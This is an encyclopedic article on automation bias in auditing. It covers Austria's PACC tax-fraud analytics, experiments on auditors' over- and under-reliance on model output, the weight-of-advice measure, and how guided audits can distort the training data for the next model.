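# Automation bias in auditing: how model output shown in advance affects the auditor's findings

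## What auditors are told before they open a case

Automation bias in auditing is the tendency of human auditors to give a computer's output more weight than its reliability warrants. It has become a practical problem because tax offices, audit firms and benefit agencies run predictive models over their files and increasingly show auditors some of the output before they open a case. One view is that this steers auditors toward the model's conclusion. Another is that auditors more often disregard the output. A more optimistic view is that auditors who start with a good hint find more problems and estimate the amounts involved more accurately.

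An audit is a check on somebody's records by a person who did not prepare them. Tax auditors check whether a business has reported the tax it owes, auditors of company accounts check whether the accounts are fair, and benefit investigators check whether a claimant had a right to the money. In each field, the auditor first has to decide what to examine, because nobody has time to read every invoice of a medium-sized firm. The auditor then has to decide whether something is wrong. A strange entry may be fraud, a slip, or a lawful arrangement that looks strange. If something is wrong, the auditor must also say by how much, since a tax bill needs a figure. Early mistakes affect the later steps, because an auditor who never opens an account cannot find the errors in it.

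Tax offices brought in models largely to choose which cases to audit. A model that picks one company out of thousands has usually computed more than a yes or no, and the office can pass the rest on to the auditor. *Advance information* is anything a model produces about a case that the auditor sees before or during the review. A *risk flag* marks the case as likely to contain an error or fraud, and a *risk score* expresses that likelihood as a number. A *highlighted area* is a part of the file that the model marks as suspicious. A *predicted amount* is the model's estimate of the figure the auditor has to determine, such as the tax still owed. A highlighted area can affect where the auditor looks, a flag or score can affect whether the auditor expects to find anything wrong, and a predicted amount can affect the size of the bill.

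Auditors of company accounts get comparable help. According to the *Technology Catalog of Issues Proposed Actions* (2025) from the IAASB, the board that writes international auditing standards, technology can help auditors work through more data, spot unusual trends and challenge a company's management more effectively. However, a tax office provides the best description of what an auditor receives.

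### The Austrian system

Since 2014, the Austrian finance ministry has used predictive analytics against tax fraud, fitting mathematical models to past cases and then applying them to new ones. In 2016/17 it founded a unit for this work, the Predictive Analytics Competence Center (PACC). Outsiders had difficulty learning what the unit's models did; the University of Antwerp's *State of use of AI tax systems* calls the ministry's own report "particularly vague" on the point. In *Exploring the Use of Predictive Analytics by Austrian Tax Authorities*, Staudinger, Schuetz and Luketina (2025) provided much of the missing information by interviewing the unit's experts and surveying the auditors who receive its cases.

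Experienced auditors used to select most cases themselves, reading through taxpayers' data and sending on whatever looked worst. Some of the older routes to an audit remain. A company may be audited because nobody has audited it for years, because it was picked at random, or because someone complained. Models are used for the risk criterion, under which a case is worth auditing if the audit will probably bring in at least €10,000 of additional tax.

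PACC's general design is a set of rules rather than a single large model, because companies and ways of cheating differ too much. Each rule has a condition that a case either meets or does not. Some conditions express what experienced investigators know. Others depend on the output of a statistical model, so that a rule triggers when, say, a classifier puts the company in a suspicious class. Every triggered rule adds to the final result according to a weight set by a data scientist. A rule may count for little when it triggers alone but for a lot when certain others trigger with it. The data scientist can also switch off rules that do not suit the case, such as one whose model was trained on firms of a completely different size or industry. The result may be a fraud score, which in Staudinger and colleagues' example runs from 0 to 999, with higher scores meaning higher risk. Next to each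 rule, the screen shows its weight as a traffic light (low, medium or high), which gives the user a rough idea of what drove the score.

For example, about 150 rules help identify missing traders, companies that charge their customers value added tax and then vanish without paying it to the state, while the customers reclaim what they paid. One rule with a high weight triggers if a person at the company has links to another company on the watchlist of Eurofisc, the EU countries' warning network for this kind of fraud. Having fewer than four employees carries a medium weight, and sharing an address with more than 13 companies carries a low one. Because missing traders do not last long, PACC scores all current cases twice a month and sends those with the highest scores to the auditors.

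For ordinary company audits, PACC instead learns from the records of a great many past audits. It groups the audited companies into clusters of similar firms and trains a separate classifier on each cluster to tell likely fraud from the rest. PACC assigns each new company to the cluster it most resembles, and that cluster's classifier scores it. Expert rules were also tried for these audits but dropped because they did not improve the predictions.

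An expert rule comes with an explanation the auditor can read, because someone had to put the suspicion into words to write the rule. A classifier may offer no explanation, and when a rule relies on such a "black box", the data scientists can only occasionally supply a written one. So company auditors, who have larger files to review, presumably often get less explanation for the suspicion.

An auditor who takes on a case from PACC may receive conspicuous areas in the taxpayer's reports, written explanations of the rules that were triggered, and the back payment the model predicts. In the terms used above, the first are highlighted areas and the last is a predicted amount. The explanations fall between a flag and a highlighted area, since they both suggest that something is wrong and indicate where to look. Staudinger and colleagues do not list the score among their examples, but an auditor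 who knows that PACC proposed the case already knows that it scored high, which works as a risk flag on its own.

Formally, none of this information decides a case. The Austrian Federal Ministry of Finance's *Predictive Analytics Competence Center Predictive Analytics*, a web page on the unit, describes PACC as a service department that supplies information on high-risk cases, and stresses that the auditing bodies alone impose claims for back taxes. The human decision protects the taxpayer from the model's mistakes, but less well if the model's output has already influenced that decision.

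### Large sums, and what they leave open

The system handles so many cases that even a small effect on auditors would matter. *Predictive Analytics in der Finanzverwaltung* (2024), a slide deck by Christian Weinzinger, head of the Predictive Analytics Competence Center, reports about 6.5 million risk-scored cases in 2023 and another 27.5 million that went through compliance checks. About 376,000 of these looked implausible and were examined, and the tax recovered that year came to €185.5 million. That is roughly €490 per examined case, far below the €10,000 that justifies a company audit, so most of these examinations were probably small checks on ordinary returns.

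On 13 August 2025 the ministry announced €354 million in additional revenue for 2024 (Olivo, 2025, *Austria Says AI Tools Helped It Gain €354M In Tax Revenue*). *AI Hunts Tax Evaders*, a news agency report on VOL.AT, gives a figure of 6.6 million "audits" for the same year. These must be cases that models scored, because no tax office of Austria's size sends out auditors 6.6 million times a year.

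A good model raises revenue by sending auditors to the right companies, even if they never see the areas it highlights, so higher revenue may not show that the hints help them. The slides give an example from the assessment of employees' tax returns, where the unit aimed to cut the number of cases by 40% without losing revenue and ended up with 40% fewer cases and 40% more revenue. That result comes from choosing cases better and doesn't show how hints affect an auditor's judgment when they arrive with the case.

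PACC cannot easily separate the two effects either. It can compare how often its own cases turn out to be fraud with how often cases from other routes do, but Staudinger and colleagues point out that each result depends on both the hints and the auditor's skill, so it can't be credited to the model alone. Results also take half a year or longer to come back, and they can be wrong. If an auditor overlooks a fraud, the case enters the records with the wrong label, and those records are used to train the next model. If the auditor looked only at what the old model flagged, the new one would have little chance of learning about anything else.

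### The warning and the answers from auditors

Staudinger and colleagues write that the additional information may steer auditors "into a certain direction" and so influence their final decisions. To counter this, PACC wants auditors to carry out a regular audit of the whole case, regardless of the hints, and not only follow up the risks that led to its selection. It is unclear how binding this is, because the article says that PACC "recommends" the regular audit but refers to it as a requirement a sentence later.

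Auditors don't read everything in a regular audit. They follow a general guideline on how to proceed and which parts of a company to cover, and adapt it to the firm. Staudinger and colleagues remark that it makes no sense to spend time on an area where an overview already shows no sign of fraud. The auditor therefore still has to judge how closely to examine each area, and highlighting an area could well bias that judgment.

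Another reason not to simply withhold the hints is that PACC can compare a company with many similar ones, which an auditor working from a single file cannot do. For example, a firm's documents may all be in order even though its personnel costs are far lower than those of similar firms. The auditor would find nothing wrong from the file alone, but an auditor who sees the comparison knows to examine the payroll more closely.

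The researchers sent 13 questions to 146 tax auditors with offices in Vienna or Graz, and 31 replied, a response rate of 21.2%. They analysed the answers qualitatively, sorting them by theme. They also held two interviews with experts from PACC.

One auditor admitted that "one is tempted to work off only the PACC points" in order to finish quickly. The same auditor called PACC "not bad" but worried most about young colleagues, who might rush into detailed evaluations and diagrams before forming an overall impression of the company. Another described being "guided into test materials that one would not otherwise have seen". This is the intended benefit of PACC, but the auditor added that one is not so well versed in these materials. A hint can lead an auditor to a real problem, but it can also lead to material where the auditor is less able to judge whether a problem is real.

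Many respondents, however, said they got too little information about why the system had picked a case. One wrote that the focus of the selection was often impossible to understand, and another that the information "could not always be reconstructed". According to one of the PACC experts, team leaders always ask first why a company should be audited at all. Auditors who cannot find out the reason for a hint may follow it blindly or ignore it, and the survey does not show which happens more often. Staudinger and colleagues conclude that the ministry has to provide enough information to reveal new patterns of fraud, but not so much that auditors neglect the rest of the file.

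All this evidence is testimony. The study is qualitative and does not measure any effect on audit results. The auditor who wrote of temptation did not say how often anyone gives in to it. Nearly four in five of those asked did not reply, and those who did may well have had stronger feelings about the system than the rest. To measure whether the hints steer auditors, a researcher would have to give comparable cases to auditors with and without them and compare the findings. The Austrian study does establish that a real tax office gives auditors these kinds of information, that the researchers see a risk in this, and that at least one auditor recognises the temptation.

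Wider oversight of the system was also unfinished at the last outside review. Austria's court of audit (Rechnungshof Österreich) reported in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Bundesverwaltung* (2025) that, as of June 2024, the ministry had not done an AI-specific risk classification for its predictive analytics applications, although it had taken the federal guide on digital administration and ethics into account.

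### Ways of leaning too far, or not far enough

Researchers have several terms for the ways model output might steer an auditor, and the broadest is automation bias. *Technology Frequently Asked Questions*, guidance from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), describes it as a tendency to favour the output of automated systems even when human reasoning or contradictory information raises doubts about it. According to the same guidance, technology may also reduce some of an auditor's other biases, such as overconfidence or the wish to agree with the group, because software has no such wishes.

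An auditor shows automation bias when they give a model's output more weight than its record justifies, or hold on to it despite better evidence in the file. An auditor who follows a flag that is nearly always right is behaving sensibly.

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. Suppose the model has marked the payroll of the firm with the low personnel costs. The file shows that the two owners do most of the work themselves and live off the profits, so there are few wages to report. If the auditor writes up undeclared wages anyway, accepting the model's wrong output, that is an *error of commission*. Now suppose the firm has also booked the renovation of an owner's private house as a business expense, and the model has not marked the repairs account. If the auditor misses this because the account was not marked, that is an *error of omission*. Errors of omission are much harder to catch.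 The taxpayer can dispute a wrong finding, but there is no record of a missed one. Even if it is discovered later, somebody has to show that the auditor would have found it without the system, since auditors also miss things when they work without a model.

*Anchoring* is the tendency of a numerical judgment to shift toward a figure seen beforehand. An auditor who reads a predicted amount of €50,000 just before estimating a restaurant's unrecorded cash takings will tend to give an estimate closer to €50,000 than they otherwise would have. A figure that doesn't come from a machine, such as the adjustment from last year's audit, can have the same effect.

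The *default effect* is the tendency to keep an entry that is already filled in. Here the audit form opens with €50,000 in the box for additional tax, and the auditor leaves it there. The outcome may look like anchoring, but an anchored auditor makes a distorted estimate, while an auditor under the default effect may never make one. An office could remove the default by leaving the box empty, but the anchor would remain if the number still appeared elsewhere on the page.

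The last term, *algorithm aversion*, describes the opposite tendency, giving advice less weight because it comes from a machine. An auditor shows it by ignoring the model's flag on the payroll when they would have followed up the same suspicion from a colleague. If auditors in tax offices mostly react this way, a rule against relying too much on the model's hints addresses the wrong problem.

For predicted amounts there is a simple way to put a number on how far somebody leans. It needs a first estimate, then the advice, then a final estimate. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

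weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an auditor estimates the unpaid tax in a file at €20,000, then sees the model's figure of €50,000 and settles on €38,000. The model's figure is €30,000 above the first estimate, and the auditor moved €18,000 toward it, so the weight is 18,000 ÷ 30,000 = 0.6. Ignoring the model would have given 0, and copying it would have given 1. The weight is unreliable when the first estimate and the model's figure are close together. If the first estimate were €48,000, an auditor who ended at €54,000 for some unrelated reason would have a weight of 3. If the two figures were equal, the formula would divide by zero.

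The right weight depends on how accurate the model is compared with the auditor, so a high weight alone does not prove automation bias. Suppose the weight is 0.6. If the tax really owed was €45,000, moving toward the model's figure reduced the auditor's error from €25,000 to €7,000, and a larger move would have been better. If it was €22,000, the same move increased the error from €2,000 to €16,000.

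### Two kinds of independent audit

The formula requires an estimate made before the auditor sees the advice, which an auditor in the Austrian system may not be able to provide. An auditor who receives the predicted back payment along with the case never forms such an estimate. Researchers can still look for an effect by comparing these auditors with others who did not see the figure, but they cannot calculate an individual auditor's weight of advice.

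Two safeguards are easy to confuse because both are called an independent audit. In an *unguided review*, the auditor completes a review before seeing any model output about the case. If the output is shown afterwards, the auditor can compare it with a judgment already on paper. In a *full-scope review*, the auditor sees the output from the start but still does all the work of a complete ordinary audit.

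Under the Austrian rule, auditors are to do a full-scope review. This addresses the concern that they will work off only the PACC points, because an auditor who covers the whole file will at least pass through the accounts that the model left unmarked. The rule does much less to limit the influence of the predicted amount, which the auditor has already read, and it cannot stop a written explanation from affecting how the auditor reads an ambiguous entry in a marked account. An unguided review would keep both out of the first judgment, though experiments would have to show whether auditors then reach better final results. In a system like Austria's, PACC would also have to withhold its hints until the auditor had finished a first pass. The drawback is that the auditor would make that pass without the comparison with similar firms, the one thing the auditor cannot get from the file.

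## The view that advance information steers the audit

Researchers who expect advance information to steer auditors doubt that leaving the final decision to a human, as Austria does, protects taxpayers as well as it seems to. Ruschemeier and Hondrich, in *Government Information Quarterly*, observe that the law separates fully automated decisions from human ones and relies on the human ones to ensure fairness and quality. They argue that these functions "do not hold up when the automation bias is considered". The law treats a tax bill as a human decision if an auditor signs it after reading the model's figure, however much of the bill came from the model.

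Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, warn that algorithms meant to overcome officials' biases may introduce new ones, namely automation bias and selective adherence. Selective adherence is their term for officials' tendency to adopt an algorithm's advice when it fits a stereotype. For example, an auditor who believes that restaurants cheat might accept every flag on a restaurant but question the flags on dentists. The paper tests both hypotheses in three experiments.

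*Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) notes that until recently the evidence on automation bias came from fields other than public administration, beginning with aviation. Much of the case that advance information steers the audit is therefore extrapolated from what researchers have seen pilots or doctors do.

### The theory of technology dominance

Accounting has had its own version of the argument since 1998, when Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton published the theory of technology dominance. They wanted to explain why the big professional firms had almost entirely abandoned the expert systems those firms had championed a decade earlier, and how such systems affected the people who used them. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022) expanded the theory and gathered the evidence for it in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*. They quote another researcher's question,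 "Can technology induce stupidity?", and reply that the theory would suggest it can.

The theory starts with reliance, which means taking a system's processes and outputs into account when making a decision. How much people rely on a system depends on their expertise, the complexity of the task, their familiarity with the system, and how closely its reasoning resembles what they would expect from an expert. Beginners rely on it most. Experienced people rely on it more when the task is hard and the system's method looks like their own. An experienced tax auditor who gets an unexplained suspicion from a classifier should therefore be fairly hard to steer, and a new recruit much easier. One of the Austrian auditors worried that young colleagues would be steered in this way.

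According to the theory, relying on a system does harm when the system has much more expertise than its user, because a beginner cannot tell whether its answer is reasonable. An expert can treat the same system as an "electronic colleague", weighing its answer as they would another auditor's, and should make better decisions with it. The theory therefore predicts that a hint will mainly steer people who cannot check it.

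### How a hint could shape an audit

The simplest way for advance information to steer an audit is by directing the auditor's search. An auditor with a list of suspicious areas looks there first, and may stop when the list is done. The closest measurement comes from an experiment by Seow (2011), which Sutton and colleagues describe. Novices assessed a company's internal controls, the routines meant to prevent errors and fraud, such as a rule that two people must approve each payment. One group used a system that made them say whether each control on a list was present. The other group saw a similar list but could write down strengths and weaknesses freely. The users of the stricter system missed more of the weaknesses it did not prompt them about (errors of omission). Since both groups had a list, the difference came from how tightly the system guided the search. But these were beginners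 with a general checklist, and a tax auditor with a model's suspicions about one firm may behave differently.

The flag may also affect how the auditor reads the account after opening it. Many odd entries have both an innocent and a guilty explanation, and an auditor who expects fraud may not look for the innocent one. The most vivid accounts come from American health care. Since 2011 the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for older people, has used a data system to pick out suspicious claims. Private contractors then audit the hospices, home-care firms and other providers that submitted them. Koreff, Weisner and Sutton (2021), in *Data Analytics (Ab)Use in Healthcare Fraud Audits*, interviewed 40 people who worked for such providers. All but one of the providers had been audited.

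One of them complained of being "presumed guilty by a statistical analytic". A hospice came under suspicion because its patients lived too long, which may mean either that it admits people who are not dying or that it looks after them well. A home-care firm had to explain why its revenue had grown from about $270,000 to nearly $2 million in a year. It had operated for only about four months of the first year. When the chief executive asked what the normal growth rate was, the auditor said that there was no published figure, but that this was "higher than expected".

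In *Exploring the Impact of Technology Dominance on Audit Professionalism*, Koreff, Baudot and Sutton (2023) report from interviews with audited providers that the auditors "apply judgment in deference to technology". The providers could not see how the auditors reasoned and had cause to resent them, but when the researchers checked whether they simply disliked auditors, they found that the providers spoke well of those from other government agencies. The interviews make it reasonable to infer, but do not show, that a flag changes how auditors read ambiguous evidence. Some support comes from tax compliance work. Sutton and colleagues, summarizing two studies, report that certain system prompts led novices into harmful decisions, while more experienced people took in the same prompts without overreacting. Sutton is also one of the two founders of the theory of technology dominance, so neither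 paper is independent support for it.

Agreeing with a model is also easier to defend than disagreeing with it. An auditor who reports undeclared wages in a flagged payroll can point to the flag, while one who clears the same payroll has to say why and will look careless if fraud turns up later. For *AI Use in Auditing*, Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed 14 people, most of them partners and managers at large audit firms. The firms generally leave their AI tools optional, but they similarly require a manager who does not use one to explain why. They treat the explanation as feedback for improving the tool, and it concerns the use of the tool rather than disagreement with its results. The study did not measure whether auditors agree with a model to avoid having to explain a disagreement.

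The interviewees knew about automation bias and thought that training and narrowly designed tools would control it. Seethamraju and Hecimovic say this may be optimistic and call for evidence from other people, including the audited companies. Doctors, at least, sometimes give up a correct opinion that a system does not share. In a study by Goddard and colleagues (2014), which Sutton and colleagues cite, physicians dropped their own diagnosis when it was not on the system's list of options, and in 5.2% of all cases the dropped diagnosis was right. They may have lacked a justification for keeping it or simply trusted the system more than themselves.

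Time pressure also steers auditors toward the flagged points. A search for unflagged problems has no set end, so with the next file waiting, closing the listed points can feel like finishing the job. One Austrian auditor admitted to this temptation. Sutton and colleagues propose that beginners put more mental effort into completing the system's tasks than into the decision those tasks are meant to support. They cite junior auditors who admitted that they did not really know what they were doing when they completed automated tasks, and others at a large firm who thought they were better auditors than their predecessors because the tasks had become so easy. This evidence is all self-reported, and measuring the effect of time pressure would require giving auditors the same hints under different deadlines.

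### Effort and motivation

Even an auditor with plenty of time may make less effort when a system has already done part of the analysis. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters expect generative AI such as ChatGPT to have this effect. They build on self-determination theory, according to which people work willingly when they feel in control, competent and connected to others. An auditor who mostly documents the software's conclusions may feel less of all three. Holmstrom and Peters predict that the loss of motivation will carry over into later tasks, including those the auditor does without AI.

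Their plan is a registered report, in which researchers set out their hypotheses and methods before they collect any data. It has two experiments, each with a target of 120 auditors. In one, junior auditors check a bank's allowance for loan losses, the money it sets aside for loans it does not expect to get back. Half do the steps themselves, and the other half write down the outcome after watching a ChatGPT-like program do most of them. Both groups spend the same time on the task and then answer questions about their motivation.

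The researchers hope to recruit more senior auditors for the other experiment, which adds another bank's file that everyone judges without AI. Some of the problems in that file are obvious, but auditors can find others only by combining several pieces of information. The researchers will record how long each person spends on each piece. Before the auditors start on this file, the researchers will ask half of them to rank a list of reasons why the work is rewarding in itself, to see whether the reminder restores some of the motivation.

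Only the proposal appears to be public, so there are no results yet. Earlier research supports part of the causal chain. Holmstrom and Peters cite Kadous and Zhou (2019), who found that auditors attend to more clues and process them more deeply when their interest in the work itself is uppermost in their minds. It is still only a prediction that the software lowers this interest. Even a clear result might apply only partly to hints, because a tax auditor who receives a hint has more left to do than someone who watches a program complete the task.

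Auditors who get too little practice could lose their skills over several years. Sutton and colleagues describe a company that adopted a system for corporate tax planning and dropped it a few years later. By then, the people who had once done the task could no longer do it on their own. If the same happened in a tax office, the rule requiring a full-scope review would gradually become less effective, because auditors would have less practice at searching where the model had flagged nothing.

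### When the office already has a preference

Even without a model, auditors often know before an audit what conclusion their superiors hope to hear. In *Is sophistication always better?*, Koreff and Perreault (2022) tested how that knowledge and an impressive tool together affect auditors' judgment. According to Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment*, the participants were 84 auditors of company accounts, all from one researcher's professional network.

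The case concerned goodwill, the amount a company has paid for a business beyond the value of its separate assets. If the business loses value, the company may have to write the goodwill down. Management had concluded no write-down was necessary, but the researchers had planted errors and inconsistent assumptions in the papers, which implied management had overvalued the business. The auditors had to make a preliminary judgment of how reasonable the valuation was.

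The researchers told some auditors that the engagement partner, the senior person in charge of the audit, thought earlier audits had been too sceptical. They told the others that the partner thought earlier audits had not been sceptical enough. They also described the analytics tool as either more or less sophisticated than others on the market. Auditors who knew that the partner wanted less scepticism gave too much weight to evidence that supported the partner's preference if they believed the tool was sophisticated. This did not happen when the same tool was described as less sophisticated. When the partner wanted more scepticism, the description made no difference.

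Since all other information was the same, the tool's output cannot explain the result. Koreff and Perreault attribute it to the evaluation the auditors expected. Auditors with a sophisticated tool thought their supervisor would rate them more favourably for reaching the conclusion the client wanted. The researchers think that when the partner was worried about missed errors, the auditors' own fear of loss dominated, so the tool's reputation had little additional effect.

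In a tax office, this makes it hard to tell whether the model or the office is influencing the auditor. PACC sends out a case because it expects additional tax, and the ministry announces the extra revenue every year. An auditor who finds nothing may disappoint the office as well as contradict the model, and one who reports a large finding may be following either. An unguided review would remove the model's influence but not the office's. However, the experiment found the extra influence only toward leniency, and a tax office presumably wants the opposite. Another experiment, with tax auditors, would be needed to find out whether a tool's reputation also pushes people toward larger claims.

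In the Medicare audits, the institution had an interest in finding fraud. Counting only actual savings, the data system returned 51 cents for every dollar spent in 2012 and $1.08 in 2015. Official reports gave the returns as $3.30 and $11.50, but Koreff and colleagues point out that those figures include projected savings. The reported success still helped the programme spread to Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, and all the new contracts went to firms already doing the audits. An auditor at one of these firms would have had reasons to believe a flag even if it had appeared without a score or explanation.

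### The feedback loop

Steering affects more than the case at hand if the office trains its next model on the findings. The numbers in the following example are invented. An office audits 100 files, each with ten areas, such as payroll, travel and repairs. The model flags two areas in every file. Of the flagged areas, 30% contain an error, and of the eight unflagged ones, 5% do:

flagged areas: 100 × 2 × 0.30 = 60 errors

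unflagged areas: 100 × 8 × 0.05 = 40 errors

This model is useful, since an area it flags is six times as likely to contain an error. An audit that catches every error finds 100, including 40 in areas the model did not flag. If the auditors examine only the flagged areas, they find the other 60, and their records show no errors that the model missed.

Most real audits would fall in between. Suppose the auditors catch every error in the flagged areas and a share *d* of those in the unflagged areas. The model's apparent success, meaning the share of recorded errors it had flagged, is then 60 ÷ (60 + 40*d*).

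| Share of unflagged errors caught (*d*) | Errors found | Model's apparent success |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 60% |
| 50% | 80 | 75% |
| 25% | 70 | 86% |
| 0% | 60 | 100% |

So the less the auditors find outside the flags, the better the model looks, although it is the same model in every row.

If nobody examined the unflagged areas, the data scientists have to decide how to treat them when they train the next model. If they label these areas as free of errors, the training data will contain 800 examples labelled clean, 40 of them wrongly, and the new model will treat such areas as carrying no risk. If they leave these areas out, the new model will have examples only from the kinds of area that the old one flagged, and its predictions for the rest will be little better than guesses. In both cases, the new model will probably flag much the same areas again.

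Suppose taxpayers notice that nobody checks repairs, which the model never flags, and the error rate there rises from 5% to 20%. The 100 repairs accounts then contain 20 errors instead of 5, which brings the total to 115. An audit of the flagged areas still finds 60. The model's true success rate has fallen from 60% to 52%, but the records still show 100%.

Errors of commission distort the records too. Of the 200 flagged areas, 140 contain no error. If the auditors trust the flag in 20 of these and record an error, the records show errors in 40% of the flagged areas instead of 30%, and the next model trains on 20 errors that never happened. Some of these will be removed when taxpayers dispute them.

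Some parts of this account are well documented. PACC trains its classifiers on past audits, and one part of the Medicare system searches for patterns associated with frauds that auditors have already detected. Seow measured how much the search narrowed, though only among novices, and Koreff and Perreault measured how a supervisor's preference influenced practising auditors. Two other parts are inferences, namely that tax auditors narrow their search in the same way and that models trained on their findings become narrower from one round to the next. Both depend on *d*, which an office cannot work out from guided audits alone. To estimate it, the office would have to audit some cases, such as a random sample, in full regardless of the model's output.

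## The view that auditors disregard models too often

Some accounting researchers worry that auditors rely on models too little, the reverse of automation bias. In their experiments, trained auditors gave sound advice less weight when it came from a computer, a tendency called algorithm aversion. If most auditors lean this way, warning them against trusting a model could make their judgments worse. For example, an auditor might estimate the unpaid tax at €20,000 before seeing the model's figure of €50,000, when the tax owed is €45,000. With a weight of advice of 0.4, the auditor moves 40% of the way to the model's figure and ends at €32,000, which is €13,000 too low. If a warning cuts the weight to 0.2, the final figure falls to €26,000 and the error grows to €19,000.

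### The same evidence from a person and from a machine

Much of this worry stems from an experiment that Commerford, Dennis and colleagues published as *Man Versus Machine* (2022). An earlier working version, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the design. The participants were 170 auditors from the four largest accounting firms, with about four years' experience on average. They judged a fictional bank's allowance for loan losses. Their own firm's evidence suggested that the bank had set aside too little, which could overstate its earnings by $28 million. The firm and the bank disagreed about the value of the property securing the loans. The firm had consulted three price indices, while the bank's managers had used only the two most favourable to them.

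Some auditors read that their firm's evidence came from its human valuation specialists, and others that it came from its AI system. The evidence and the description of its accuracy were the same for both groups. The researchers also varied whether the bank's managers applied market data uniformly to all the loans or relied on the judgment of loan officers. Each auditor then proposed a correction to the bank's figure.

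| Bank's method | Average correction, evidence from specialists | Average correction, evidence from AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform market data | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Loan officers' judgment | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

When the bank's method looked systematic, the corrections were more than 40% smaller if the evidence came from the AI system. The gap in the second row is small enough to be due to chance. So these auditors discounted the AI system's evidence only when the client's case looked strong.

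Nobody in the experiment made a first estimate, so a strict weight of advice can't be calculated. A rough equivalent uses the bank's figure as the starting point and the full $28 million as the advice. In the first row, this gives about 0.71 when the advice came from the specialists and 0.40 when it came from the AI system. Even the auditors who discounted the AI system most moved about two fifths of the way toward its advice.

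The auditors doubted the AI system's expertise more than the specialists', and they expected the bank's managers to be harder to persuade with its evidence. Neither explains the result, which remained when Commerford and colleagues adjusted for these answers. However, the researchers left out 29 people who could not correctly say where the evidence came from or how the bank had made its estimate. With all 199 participants included, the difference between the two rows was no longer statistically significant. Only 4% of the participants had worked with an AI system on an audit, so some of the aversion may have come from unfamiliarity.

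Auditors also distinguish between kinds of system. Ulla and Commerford (2023), in *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, gave 100 auditors, who averaged more than seven years' experience, a dispute over the value of a patent for drilling technology. The client had written the patent down by $13.2 million, and the audit firm's system implied a further write-down of $10.5 million. Some auditors read that the system learned and adapted over time, and others read that its algorithms were fixed. The patent's value depended on the future price of natural gas, and the researchers also varied how uncertain that price looked.

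When gas prices looked uncertain, the average correction was $6.59 million with the learning system and $4.97 million with the fixed one. That difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, although the overall pattern meets it. When prices looked steadier, there was no reliable difference. A learning system is harder to explain than a fixed one, so a general dislike of black boxes would have produced the opposite result. The final version of the study appeared in *The Accounting Review* in 2025. In Gies Business (2025), *Study: Auditors trust adaptive AI more when uncertainty rises*, Ulla concludes that how a firm describes its system can strongly influence how much people rely on it.

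A second experiment measured the weight of advice directly, though among 145 people with business degrees rather than auditors. They estimated the patent's value, saw a system's figure that was 20% lower, and could then revise their own. The average weight was 0.75 for the learning system under high uncertainty and between 0.62 and 0.64 in the other three groups. A weight of 0.5 would mean moving halfway to the system's figure, so on average these people gave that figure more weight than their own. Neither experiment included a group that received the same advice from a human, so they can't show whether people discount advice because it comes from a machine.

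### Why experienced auditors hold back

Auditors may disregard models because they cannot see how the machine reached its answer. In *The Effect of Opaque Audit Methods and Auditor Ownership on Reliance*, Holmstrom (2021) gave senior auditors at two of the four largest firms a client's estimate of its future warranty costs and a much higher independent estimate. For some, the independent estimate came from a predictive model that displayed only the inputs and the result. Others saw the whole calculation in a spreadsheet. Holmstrom also let some of the auditors choose one critical input.

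Across the whole sample, neither change had a clear effect. But among auditors with experience of such tasks, those who had an opaque figure and no say in it relied on it least, and choosing the one input was enough to close the gap. Holmstrom suggests that less experienced auditors may instead rely on an opaque figure "blindly". The sample was split by experience only after the first analysis had found no clear effect, so the result is weak evidence on its own. But the theory of technology dominance would predict it, since beginners cannot check the answer.

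Experienced auditors may also feel that AI devalues what they know. *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with highly experienced auditors, who began by ranking their own skills. Most put analytical thinking and problem solving near the top, and data analytics and IT near the bottom. Some then wrote about their strongest skills and others about their weakest. They were then given an apparently unrelated audit case, in which a valuation specialist pointed out that the client's proposed discount rate, the rate that converts future income into a value today, was aggressive. The specialist's conclusion was always the same, but in some versions the specialist had relied heavily on AI to reach it.

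Moone (2026) reports in *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* that auditors who had just written about their weakest skills gave the AI-heavy advice less weight and thought the specialist less competent, while those who had written about their strengths did not. The second experiment added a neutral group, which described the commute to work. Auditors who had written about their strengths gave the AI-heavy advice more weight than the neutral group did.

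Peecher and colleagues argue that apparent aversion to algorithms may be self-protection. They add that this aversion made the auditors less sceptical, because anyone who discounted the specialist was left with the client's aggressive figure. This depends on the advice being good, as it was in every version of the case. A writing exercise that makes auditors more receptive to good advice could also make them more receptive to bad advice, and a tax office would want to know whether it does before adopting it. The adviser was also a human colleague who used AI, so the result may not apply to a flag that comes directly from a model.

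False alarms are a more ordinary reason for auditors to disregard a tool. Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) found that practising auditors were less sceptical toward red flags from data analytics tools when the tools raised more false alarms. This is sensible up to a point. If each flag takes two hours to follow up and one in three is right, the auditor spends six hours for every real problem found. If only one in 20 is right, the auditor spends 40. An auditor who stops following up flags in the second case may have judged the tool correctly, but will still miss a real fraud when the tool flags one.

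### A red flag that auditors left alone

In a tax office like Austria's, auditors receive the results of tests that somebody else built. Li, Brazel and colleagues (2023), in *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors' Professional Skepticism*, examined whether inheriting a test makes auditors less likely to act on its results. The final version appeared in the *Journal of Accounting Research* in September 2025. In the study, 173 auditors from four firms in the Netherlands checked a company's sales figure. Most of the data agreed with the reported growth, but the number of employees, the floor space and similar measures had fallen sharply, which may mean that the company had invented some of its sales.

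One group helped develop five charts of the data. They planned which data to use, read how many hours they had supposedly spent on the work, and drew one chart, though not the one with the warning sign. A second group learned that a colleague named Sam had made the charts. A third group also received a memo from Sam about the hours spent choosing, collecting and checking the data. All three groups then worked with the same charts, under the same tight budget and approaching deadline.

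| Group | Wanted more testing | Would follow up or report the warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Helped develop the charts | 54% | 37% |
| Inherited the charts | 26% | 21% |
| Inherited the charts with a memo | 34% | 47% |

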